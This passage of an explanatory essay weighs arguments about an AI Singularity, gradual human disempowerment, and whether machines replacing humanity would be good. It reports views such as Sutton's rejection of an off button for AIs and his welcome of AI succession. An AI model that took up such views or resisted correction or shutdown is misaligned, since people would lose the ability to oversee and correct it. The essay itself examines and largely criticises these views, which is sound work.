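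Smith expects governments to stop AI from taking the resources people need, either by taxing its owners or by limiting data centres. He favours some limit, though perhaps not the hard cap proposed by the American senator Bernie Sanders. The economic dispute is therefore largely political. Smith is probably right that voters would demand protection, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether voters would still influence governments.

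The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that it leaves out the people who would fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that counteracts it. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also thinks that people react to what they expect as much as to what has happened, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Workers who expected to become useless might therefore organise long before that happened.

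This objection seems right about the early stages. Vinge wrote as if competition decided everything, and Kulveit and colleagues, though they propose remedies, describe a public that gives in rather easily. But Jedlička doesn't promise a peaceful outcome, and he expects the conflict itself to cause some of the worst disruption. Timing is also a problem, because strikes and elections work best while employers and governments still need people, which is when the danger is hardest to see. If people wait until their loss of influence is obvious, they may have little bargaining power left.

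### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford University study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the clearest sign of harm to workers. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs had mostly kept their places.

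AI may not be the only reason companies are hiring fewer beginners. Programming and customer service are also jobs that people can do from home, and beginners learn less when they rarely meet experienced colleagues. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023) that software engineers got more feedback on their code when their team sat together. Companies with scattered staff may have decided that beginners weren't worth training. If so, hiring of beginners should recover at companies that brought their staff back to the office, which we wouldn't expect if AI is the cause. Higher interest rates also hit technology companies in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, which makes the timing of the decline hard to interpret.

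Evidence from Denmark points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of about 25,000 workers in exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. They reported that most employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, but users saved only about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the effects on pay and hours were close to zero. The Danish result doesn't strictly contradict the Stanford one, because an average near zero for existing workers can hide a lack of openings for new ones. Competition may force companies to adopt whatever works better, but a 3 percent time saving is so far too small to put much pressure on them.

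Speeding up one task doesn't necessarily lead to many more finished products. AI can write much of a program, but somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

Employment figures can't yet settle the long-run question because people still do the tasks that machines can't. Suppose a product worth $200 takes ten tasks of an hour each, so a worker earns $20 an hour. If machines do five of the tasks almost for free, the worker finishes a product every five hours and could earn $40 an hour. If machines do nine, the worker could earn $200 an hour, as long as the product keeps its price and few others compete for the work. Once machines can also do the tenth task, the worker can earn no more than the machine costs. Wages could therefore rise for most of this period under both the hopeful forecast and the alarming one.

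Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages likewise rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. One reason to expect an early collapse is that too many people would be competing for the few tasks left. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also measure how much of national income goes to AI and how many major company decisions machines make. Both could change a great deal while almost everyone still had a job.

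## The view that the change may belong to something larger

The fourth premise, that losing control would be a great loss, is also open to dispute. Perhaps the end of the human era would be one more step in a very long development, and people should regret it no more than the end of the age when all life was microbes. Vinge, who gave the alarm its best-known form, also said a good deal in favour of this view.

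### Change and cooperation

Vinge told Kelly that technology is one with biology. His example was the rise of multicellular life, when cells that had lived alone became parts of bodies.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge gave two more specific precedents. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit each other, is a great driving force in evolution. Her most famous example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that moved into another microbe well over a billion years ago. Biologists now almost universally accept this, but are much less sure of her broader claims about how often such mergers produce new species. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as crystals of clay, which passed on irregularities in their structure as they grew, and that organic molecules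 started out as their helpers. There is little direct evidence for this.

Vinge cited both as precedents for intelligence amplification, since in each case something new grew out of something older. If that has happened before, people might become superhuman minds themselves instead of facing them as rivals.

At the end of the essay, he said he thought the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that exchange very little information. If minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, it would often be unclear who had helped or harmed whom. But he thought the new era did fit an older tradition of change and cooperation, which perhaps began before life itself. He guessed that some ethics would carry over, possibly including rules that distinguish self from others by how much information flows between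 them. He also thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He closed by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that "God is what mind becomes" once it has outgrown human comprehension.

This view is a serious answer to the fear that the end of the human era would destroy everything people care about. A mathematician who most wants a theorem proved may not mind who proves it. But most people also care about particular people, and knowledge could survive without any of them. Vinge saw this difficulty, and wrote that his vision fitted many of our happiest dreams from one angle but from another was a lot like his worst case, in which humanlike minds survive as components of something greater.

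### A thimble of dye

Kelly asked Vinge what his dream in life was. Vinge said he wanted to be much smarter and live forever, but he saw a problem with this. He said nobody could enjoy 10,000 years with a mind of human capacity, so anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing. But a creature a million times greater than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilized egg you came from, and to Vinge this began to sound like death. Kelly said it sounded like birth, and asked whether the egg had died to become him.

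Vinge compared a person's essence to indigo dye in a thimble, so dark that it looks black. When the dye is poured into a bathtub, the water is still quite blue. A few million years later, the bath is poured into a swimming pool, where some blue is still visible. Near the end of time, it is as if the thimble had been poured into the Atlantic, where all of the dye is still present but nobody could find it.

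A person could lose nearly all of their original memories and aims without losing much in any one century. If they lost a tenth of what remained each century, they would have 35 percent left after ten centuries and about half of one percent after fifty.

Kelly's comparison with an egg is less comforting than it sounds, because an egg has no plans or attachments that growth could defeat. But people have both, and they still outgrow their earlier selves. A ten-year-old might be appalled by the interests of the adult she becomes, yet few adults think they wronged the child. So the image of the dye doesn't show that endless growth would be bad for anyone. But it does show that survival comes in degrees, which slightly helps those who would welcome machine heirs. If people's own remote descendants will keep almost nothing of them, machine heirs differ less from those descendants than it first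 appears.

### People as their own successors

People who welcome the Singularity often treat three hopes as one: that people will become the successors, that machines will be humanity's heirs, and that meeting a new kind of mind is good in itself. The first was the best outcome Vinge could imagine. He hoped that the successors' knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", in which case they would have lost control without knowing it.

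The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this hope in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the Singularity in 2045 and expected people to reach it by joining their brains to computers. He insisted that the resulting civilization would still be human, because he thought going beyond limits is what humans do. But he also expected the artificial part of each mind to become far larger than the biological part. If the two start equal and the artificial part doubles every year, the brain supplies about 0.1 percent of the total after ten years and about a billionth after thirty.

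The philosopher Émile Torres doubts that the difference between this hope and the hope for machine heirs should reassure anyone. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that journalists use the word "successionism" only for the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject that belief but still want posthumans to displace the biological species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of human beings.

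For people who want to stay human, the result might be much the same. But someone who hopes to upload their own mind to a computer doesn't necessarily want anyone else to disappear, so it matters a great deal whether others could decline and go on living as they do now.

### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimates Vinge relied on, saw intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. *Mind Children* (1988) describes them as the children of human minds, who would inherit human culture but not human genes and eventually outgrow their parents. He thought people could also transfer their own minds into machines, but his main hope didn't depend on it. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these children every advantage and bow out once they themselves have nothing more to contribute.

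Moravec also drew on Cairns-Smith's theory, in which the organic helpers became better at copying themselves than the clay was, and the clay dropped out. Cairns-Smith called this genetic takeover, and Moravec expected machines to replace DNA in the same way. Vinge saw the theory as a precedent for people growing into something greater, but it is also a precedent for that greater thing continuing without them.

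The best-known defender of AI as humanity's successor today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody runs the world on behalf of a united humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

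The last step in Sutton's argument is also the second premise of the case for alarm, so he and the people he disagrees with share most of their reasoning. That step is no more certain when he uses it than when they do, and "inevitable" is too strong for a conclusion that depends on four uncertain steps.

His reasons for welcoming succession are more distinctive. He argues that people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and that building a mind would be a great success in that effort. It would also be a "major transition" for the universe, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Designed minds could understand and deliberately change what they make. He said it is "our choice"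 whether to regard such minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

Today's AI systems don't fit this description very well, since their developers can copy them exactly but mostly can't explain how they work. By Sutton's definition, they are closer to replicators than to products of design.

Sutton has at times been blunter, saying in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), "Biological extinction, that's not the point", and adding that the light of human understanding could go on "without meat humans". Bengio, responding to Sutton and to the Google co-founder Larry Page, called this playing dice with humanity's future and said it should be a crime. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong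 thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that David A. Price, who wrote the essay, coined the label "cheerful apocalyptics".

In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview in Japanese, Sutton gives a gentler version of his comparison between AIs and children. He says parents teach compassion and fairness mostly by example, and then their children become independent. He expects AIs raised in trust to learn to live alongside people, and thinks treating them as enemies may give them strong reasons to resist. He could be right, but even parents who would never want an off button for their child want courts and police to restrain a grown child who turns violent. The comparison is also limited because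 a human child grows up slowly, shares its parents' nature, and can't make a million copies of itself.

In 2026 Sutton left the company Keen to found his own laboratory. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the laboratory's aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all," and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for humans. The tone is far from "without meat humans", but he hasn't strictly contradicted himself, since people could have interesting lives in a world that machines run.

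Few people in the industry seem to go as far as Sutton. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a small group there with "successionist-lite" views, who don't mind whether humans or AIs run things, or would even prefer AIs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas would spread whether or not they are true, because people who believe their work might end humanity can relieve the strain by deciding that this would be good. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares Moravec's and Kurzweil's books to religious stories in which upheaval comes before paradise. These explanations are plausible and are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but the beliefs may still be correct even if they arose in these ways.

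### Meeting a new kind of mind

People can also hope for something from new minds without wanting them to inherit anything. Carlsmith, who found too little wonder in the story of rival species, remembers wanting to ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, "what are you?", gently, when he first used it. He thinks the words "tool" and "competitor" leave out too much, and would add "fellow creature" even before anyone knows whether these systems feel anything. He also distrusts the word "just" in the claim that a system is "just statistics", because he thinks it often expresses boredom more than knowledge.

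Carlsmith sets this wonder against the story of Treadwell, who was killed by a bear he had wanted to befriend. Treadwell seems to have thought that he and the bears would bond as "children of the universe". Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, because people and AIs, whatever they turn out to be, will have found themselves in the same world without having made it. But a stranger may not return the respect we show on that basis. He recalls a woman who loved a man so strongly that it took her a while to notice he didn't love her.

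In the documentary *Grizzly Man*, the director Werner Herzog sees no kinship or mercy in the faces of the bears Treadwell filmed, only a half-bored interest in food. Carlsmith doubts that AIs will seem like that. He expects some of them to be funny, gracious and lively when they need to be, and to understand people better than any friend does. They might still kill people, and an AI that kills might also be conscious, as human murderers are. He wants people to learn to see an AI as both a possible enemy and a fellow creature.

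This hope gives no reason to hand control to AIs. Foster could love the octopus without being ruled by it. Carlsmith warns that people whose respect depends on signs of power, perhaps without their knowing it, may come to love AIs for being so powerful, and the warning applies to admirers of machine heirs. Wonder also complicates the alarmed position, because if AIs can be wronged, there are limits to what people may do to them to stay in charge.

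### What became of the parts

Sutton's phrase "major transition" has a more exact meaning in biology. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a handful of changes in how living things store and pass on information. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes into complex cells, cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. After many of these changes, things that had been able to reproduce alone could reproduce only as part of a larger whole.

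A human mitochondrion, for example, has only 37 genes left, whereas its free-living ancestor must have had many hundreds or more. Most of the genes it now depends on are in the cell's nucleus, and the cell breaks mitochondria down when they stop working properly. The human body also disposes of tens of billions of its own cells every day, and a cell that goes back to multiplying independently is a cancer. In honeybee colonies, workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

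Mitochondria lost their independence but became very numerous, with more than a thousand in a single liver cell. Nobody pities them for that loss, because a mitochondrion has no plans and, as far as anyone knows, no experiences. A person absorbed into a larger whole in the same way would have both. So Vinge's tradition of change and cooperation is real, but it includes much of what people alarmed by a Singularity fear.

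The biology also helps in judging when cooperation lasts. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry asked why the parts don't wreck the whole by competing with each other, and much of the answer is that their interests coincide. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes because they come from one egg. A mitochondrion can reach the next generation only if the cell around it does. People and machines have some common interest like this as long as the machines need people to build and power them. If machines could build and power themselves, that common interest would largely end, and they could leave people behind, whereas mitochondria can't leave their cell. A world in which machines replaced people outright would not be a major transition in this sense, because the old parts would not be in the new whole.

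### Whether evolution is going anywhere

Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton all describe a progression from simple things to clever ones. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that such a progression can happen without anything driving it. Life began about as simple as it can be, so it could only spread toward greater complexity. He compared this to a drunkard staggering at random with a wall on one side.

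Suppose a thousand lineages start at the wall of minimum complexity, and each takes a hundred steps that are equally likely to go up or down in complexity. A lineage at the wall stays there if its next step is down. At the end, the average lineage is 7.5 steps above the wall and the most complex is typically about thirty steps above it, even though upward steps were no more likely than downward ones. The wall is still the most common position. The history of life looks somewhat like this. Bacteria remain extremely abundant, and many parasites have become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their gut.

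Other biologists see more of a direction in evolution. Simon Conway Morris points out that evolution has repeatedly arrived at the same solutions, such as camera-like eyes, and he thinks something like human intelligence was very likely to appear. But Szathmáry and Maynard Smith wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, though some plainly had. The major transitions can also make later ones possible without making them inevitable.

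Vinge suspected that the Singularity might be a normal stage for civilizations. He told Kelly that it could explain why people have found no other intelligent life, since the others may have become too weird for anyone to interact with. He also mentioned the rival theory that civilizations exterminate themselves. The failure to find other intelligent life fits both theories equally well, and it also fits the possibility that none ever existed.

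Even if evolution has a direction and machines are next, it doesn't follow that people should welcome them. Male bears sometimes kill cubs so that the mothers will be ready to mate again, and this is as much a part of evolution as cooperation is. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Thomas Henry Huxley, a defender of Darwin, argued that moral progress means resisting the cosmic process instead of imitating it. The lecture came a century before Vinge's essay and is a fairly good reply to its hopeful ending. Belonging to something larger may make a change easier to understand or bear, but whether the change is good depends on what happens to those who live through it.

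### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" in 2015 for siding with people against machines. In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the main system, and then has little left to do. Musk didn't say that people should disappear, but *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

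The charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the word, argues that giving a being's interests less weight because of its species resembles racism. Bernard Williams replied in a late essay, *The Human Prejudice*. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams's essay against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu.

Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. In his view, people who care about human beings as such need only say that human beings matter more *to us*. He asks why his opponents base moral standing on properties such as sentience or rationality. They could answer that these properties matter to us, but so does being human. If they answer instead that the world is simply better for containing these properties, they are relying on the cosmic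 point of view he rejects, with the properties people happen to have being "cheered on by the universe".

This argument works well against Sutton, who asked Patel's listeners to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". If Williams is right, nobody occupies that point of view, and anyone who claims to speak from it is reporting a human preference for intelligence or complexity. The argument is weaker against someone who simply says that suffering is bad wherever it occurs.

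Savulescu and Singer make several replies, and Grau answers most of them. Williams had observed that racists usually give no reasons for discriminating or give bad ones, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to serve as a reason without further support. Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes really work, and that Williams admitted the difference didn't prove his case. Savulescu seems right that the difference proves very little.

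Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half of their neighbours are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks most would hardly care, and concludes that species can't be what matters. Grau replies that the idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and that the silicon neighbours would count as human in the everyday sense. He argues that only this everyday idea explains certain practices, such as not eating the dead.

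That reply saves Williams's view, but if silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps a machine that shared human life closely enough could be too. Loyalty to humanity would then no longer rule it out as an heir. The neighbours, however, had lived among people all along as friends and relatives. A machine that developers had trained to seem human might only appear to have shared human life.

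Another dispute concerns the impartial observer whom some philosophers use as a standard, someone who takes account of everyone's suffering equally. Williams argued that anyone who took on all that suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that such an observer would count happiness as well. Grau replies that no sane person who felt the whole world's pain would find its pleasures much consolation. But an observer might compare joy and suffering without feeling either, much as a doctor can choose between patients without sharing their pain, so Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument. Williams's point about the cosmic view doesn't depend on his argument about the observer.

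Williams imagined benevolent aliens, wiser than people, who conclude that the universe would be better without human prejudices, or without humans. He thought people who oppose favoring humans might feel bound to collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, as people resisting even painless assimilation appeal to loyalty to their culture. Savulescu agrees that people could justifiably resist aliens who tried to kill them, but he bases this on self-interest, which he thinks can outweigh moral duty. Self-interest would give people alive now a reason to protect themselves, but much less reason to care whether there are humans in a thousand years.

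Williams wrote mostly with animals in mind, and noted that they will never "come of age" and speak for themselves, as oppressed human groups have done. Machines can already speak, and if one asked why its interests should count for less than a person's, "because you aren't human" would be much harder to say to it than to say about a cow. Grau's claim allows for this, since he argues only that being human can count morally and leaves open when and how much.

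In any case, the fourth premise doesn't need the human prejudice. Anyone who gives weight to sentience or to plans for the future has to give weight to eight billion people who have both. Even somebody who cares only about the total amount of happiness would need a reason to replace people instead of adding happy machines alongside them. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the sun's light, so a successor that could spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving it to humans. (Whether such a successor would choose to leave it is a question about its aims.)

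### What a successor would need

Most people would presumably want any successor to be conscious. If the machines felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with science and engineering without any of it being good for anyone. Sutton speaks of human consciousness continuing in machines, but nobody has shown that it can. Carlsmith says he is confused about consciousness, and treats the idea that every system that pursues goals is conscious as a hypothesis that could be false. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them. An irreversible handover would therefore risk permanently leaving the future to machines that feel nothing.

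A conscious successor could still be a terrible one. When Sutton suggested that people might think of AIs as part of humanity, Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that no one would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He would rather treat AIs as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but not planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton's doubt is also a problem for his own view, because if people share no values by which to judge the future, it is unclear by what standard they could be proud of succession.

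Continuity with humanity may matter too. The blog post *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The post favors a future of human descendants, even if it came more slowly and contained less total good, but holds that trying to build a worthy successor would be worthwhile if extinction were nearly certain anyway. Moravec might answer that machines raised on human language and science have inherited far more from people than the llamas got from the chimps. That seems true, and an AI trained on human writing probably falls somewhere between a human descendant and the llamas in the story. But even if the llamas preserved much of the chimps' culture, a person could still care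 that the chimps were sterilized.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can't freely agree to something that will happen whatever they say. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a big AI company says that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no other option once superintelligence arrives, and that the alternative he fears most is that everyone dies. He accepts this rule out of resignation, on behalf of billions of people whom nobody has asked.

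Real consent would be very difficult to get. A majority couldn't consent for those who voted no, just as a town can't vote to operate on a resident who refuses surgery. Children and people not yet born couldn't vote. And if Vinge was right about how little anyone can know of life after the Singularity, nobody would know in much detail what they were agreeing to. The nearest substitute is probably a change that people can try in part and reverse if they dislike it. Intelligence amplification might begin that way, one volunteer at a time, but volunteers who became much more capable than everyone else would soon change the choices open to those who had declined.

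## The unease itself and what it is evidence of

Many people find the idea of a Singularity disturbing before considering any of the four premises. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, compared building a superintelligence to summoning an alien species. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* quotes him calling the thought of such a mind "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario". Carlsmith's two-sentence argument, which ends in "That's scary", relies on the same reaction. If this reaction is a good guide to danger, it is itself a reason for alarm, though a fairly vague one.

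### Four things to be uneasy about

The most obvious thing to fear is death. In November 2026 a reporter asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate mankind. He said there was "a significant chance" of it, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it, according to Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

Other people would mind losing control even if everyone survived. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote the same month that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. He wants all humans to have more agency in the future, so his objection would apply even to AI that kept everyone safe and comfortable.

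People can also lose their purpose or standing while keeping their lives and their votes. Vinge heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to a computer program in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became the world's best player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. But most professionals kept playing, and many now train with programs that beat them.

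The last kind of unease is harder to describe. Vinge wrote that the Singularity was a problem partly because humankind would leave centre stage, but also because it contradicts "our most deeply held notions of being". People normally assume that a person is one mind, with a clear boundary, that lasts from birth to death. A mind that could split into ten copies and later merge some of them would break these assumptions. If you became ten people, it wouldn't be clear which of them should keep your promises or own your house.

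But losing this idea of a person may not be bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that there is no fact about whether someone in the future is you beyond facts about bodies, memories and the like. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that when he changed his mind about what a person is, the walls disappeared and he worried less about his own death. Most people don't react as Parfit did, but his example suggests that reflection can remove this kind of unease, though it could hardly remove the fear of being killed.

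Vinge remarked that he would rather view the Singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty, so his unease seems to have been partly about going through the change himself. A delay would let people alive now live out their lives in a world they understand, and it would give later generations time to prepare. It would have helped little if his trouble had been that humanity's successors might be worthless, because they would be just as worthless when they came. It is reasonable to dread going through the change, but that dread doesn't amount to a judgement that the change is bad.

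### How many people worry

Vinge expected the Singularity to "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" until everyone had heard of it. Surveys suggest he was broadly right, though their questions differ. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks about AI in daily life, while the polling company YouGov has asked about the end of the human race. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, has asked what developers should be allowed to do.

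AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which subject experts debated with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on shorter-range questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | How they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned |
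| YouGov, mid-2025 | American adults | How concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | AI researchers, from a sample of 2,778 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
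| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |

The 43 percent in the YouGov poll don't necessarily expect extinction, since someone can be concerned about a possibility they consider remote. It is also hard to disagree with a proposal to wait until something is proven safe. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken people's abilities and their connections with each other, which could happen without superintelligence.

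In a 2025 Pew study of 25 countries, about half of Americans but only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. Extinction would affect both countries equally, so the difference must reflect something else, perhaps trust in government or how people already use AI.

The probabilities are less reliable than they look. AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's *inability to control* future AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question, even though an event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so the results may overrepresent those who were worried, or those who were unworried and wanted to object.

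The form of the answer matters even more for the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 2 percent. Others answered in the form "one in so many" after seeing examples of rare events, and their median was about one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. Most people evidently have a feeling about the risk but no number for it, so they take one from whatever scale the question offers.

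The tournament's short-range forecasts do not settle whose numbers to trust. When the institute checked some of them in 2025, it found no relation between individual participants' accuracy and their worry about extinction. As groups, both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, had underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome by that year to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent.

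People inside AI companies are often more worried than outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. He knows the systems far better than a poll respondent does. But people who are already worried are more likely to choose work on alignment, so his worry may not come entirely from what he learned on the job.

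### Hinton's number and Huang's objection

The best-known estimate is Hinton's, a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within about thirty years. Its best-known critic is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run most leading AI systems. In September 2026, Huang said that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, that such warnings were "not grounded in science", and that scaring people was irresponsible (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). On Ezra Klein's podcast that month, he criticised Hinton by name, saying that a claim doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026).

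Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". He has also admitted that the figure is more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. By December he was also replying to the charge of irresponsibility, saying in Sina's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026) that researchers who believed AI threatened human survival and kept quiet would be the irresponsible ones.

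Nobody measured either the 10 percent or the 0 percent figure. Huang is right about this for the 10 percent, and Hinton agrees with him. Hinton told CNN that no one can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, which is at least as much of a problem for someone who claims certainty as for someone who gives a wide range.

The two men are also talking about different periods. If a risk of 10 to 20 percent were spread evenly over thirty years, the chance of extinction before 2030 would be 1 or 2 percent. It would be lower still if most of the danger came after superintelligence, which Hinton thinks may take up to twenty years to arrive. So Hinton could nearly agree with Huang about 2030, and Huang has said much less about 2050.

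Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists, but it is plainly too strong to say that "all of his predictions" were wrong. He worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field thought them a dead end, and the industry that buys Nvidia's chips is built on them.

The bus comparison shows how a rough number can still be useful. Someone who would refuse to board at a 10 percent risk of a crash would surely refuse at 2 percent too, so they don't need to know which figure is right. The comparison is less fair in that it ignores the purpose of the journey. A passenger can wait for the next bus, but a person having a heart attack might accept the 10 percent risk to reach the hospital. Those who expect AI to cure diseases see themselves as more like that person. Hinton would reply that most of humanity hasn't asked for the ride. He doesn't call himself a doomer and still thinks AI could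 bring a bright future. But he told the Guardian that people may turn out to have been better off without it, as 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports.

### Experiments on what produces the feeling

Psychologists have tried to find out what about machines disturbs people. In 2016, Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed participants pictures of three kinds of robot: plainly mechanical ones, two-legged ones with a roughly human shape, and androids that looked just like people. Participants expected the androids to do the most damage to humans as a group and the mechanical robots the least. In a second study, participants also thought the androids blurred the line between people and machines the most, which statistically accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids.

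The pictures gave no information about what any of the robots could do. Participants sensed more danger from robots that looked more human, but appearance is a poor guide to the harm a robot could do. A mechanical arm in a factory can crush a worker, while an android may be able to do little more than blink. However, the researchers measured expectations of damage and concerns about blurring the line between humans and machines in the same sitting, so people who already expected damage may then have decided that the androids were blurring that line.

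In 2017, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler had 92 participants watch two digital characters hold an emotional conversation in virtual reality. They told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they described the conversation as either scripted or spontaneous. Although everyone saw the same scene, it seemed eeriest to those who thought a computer was producing the sympathetic talk by itself.

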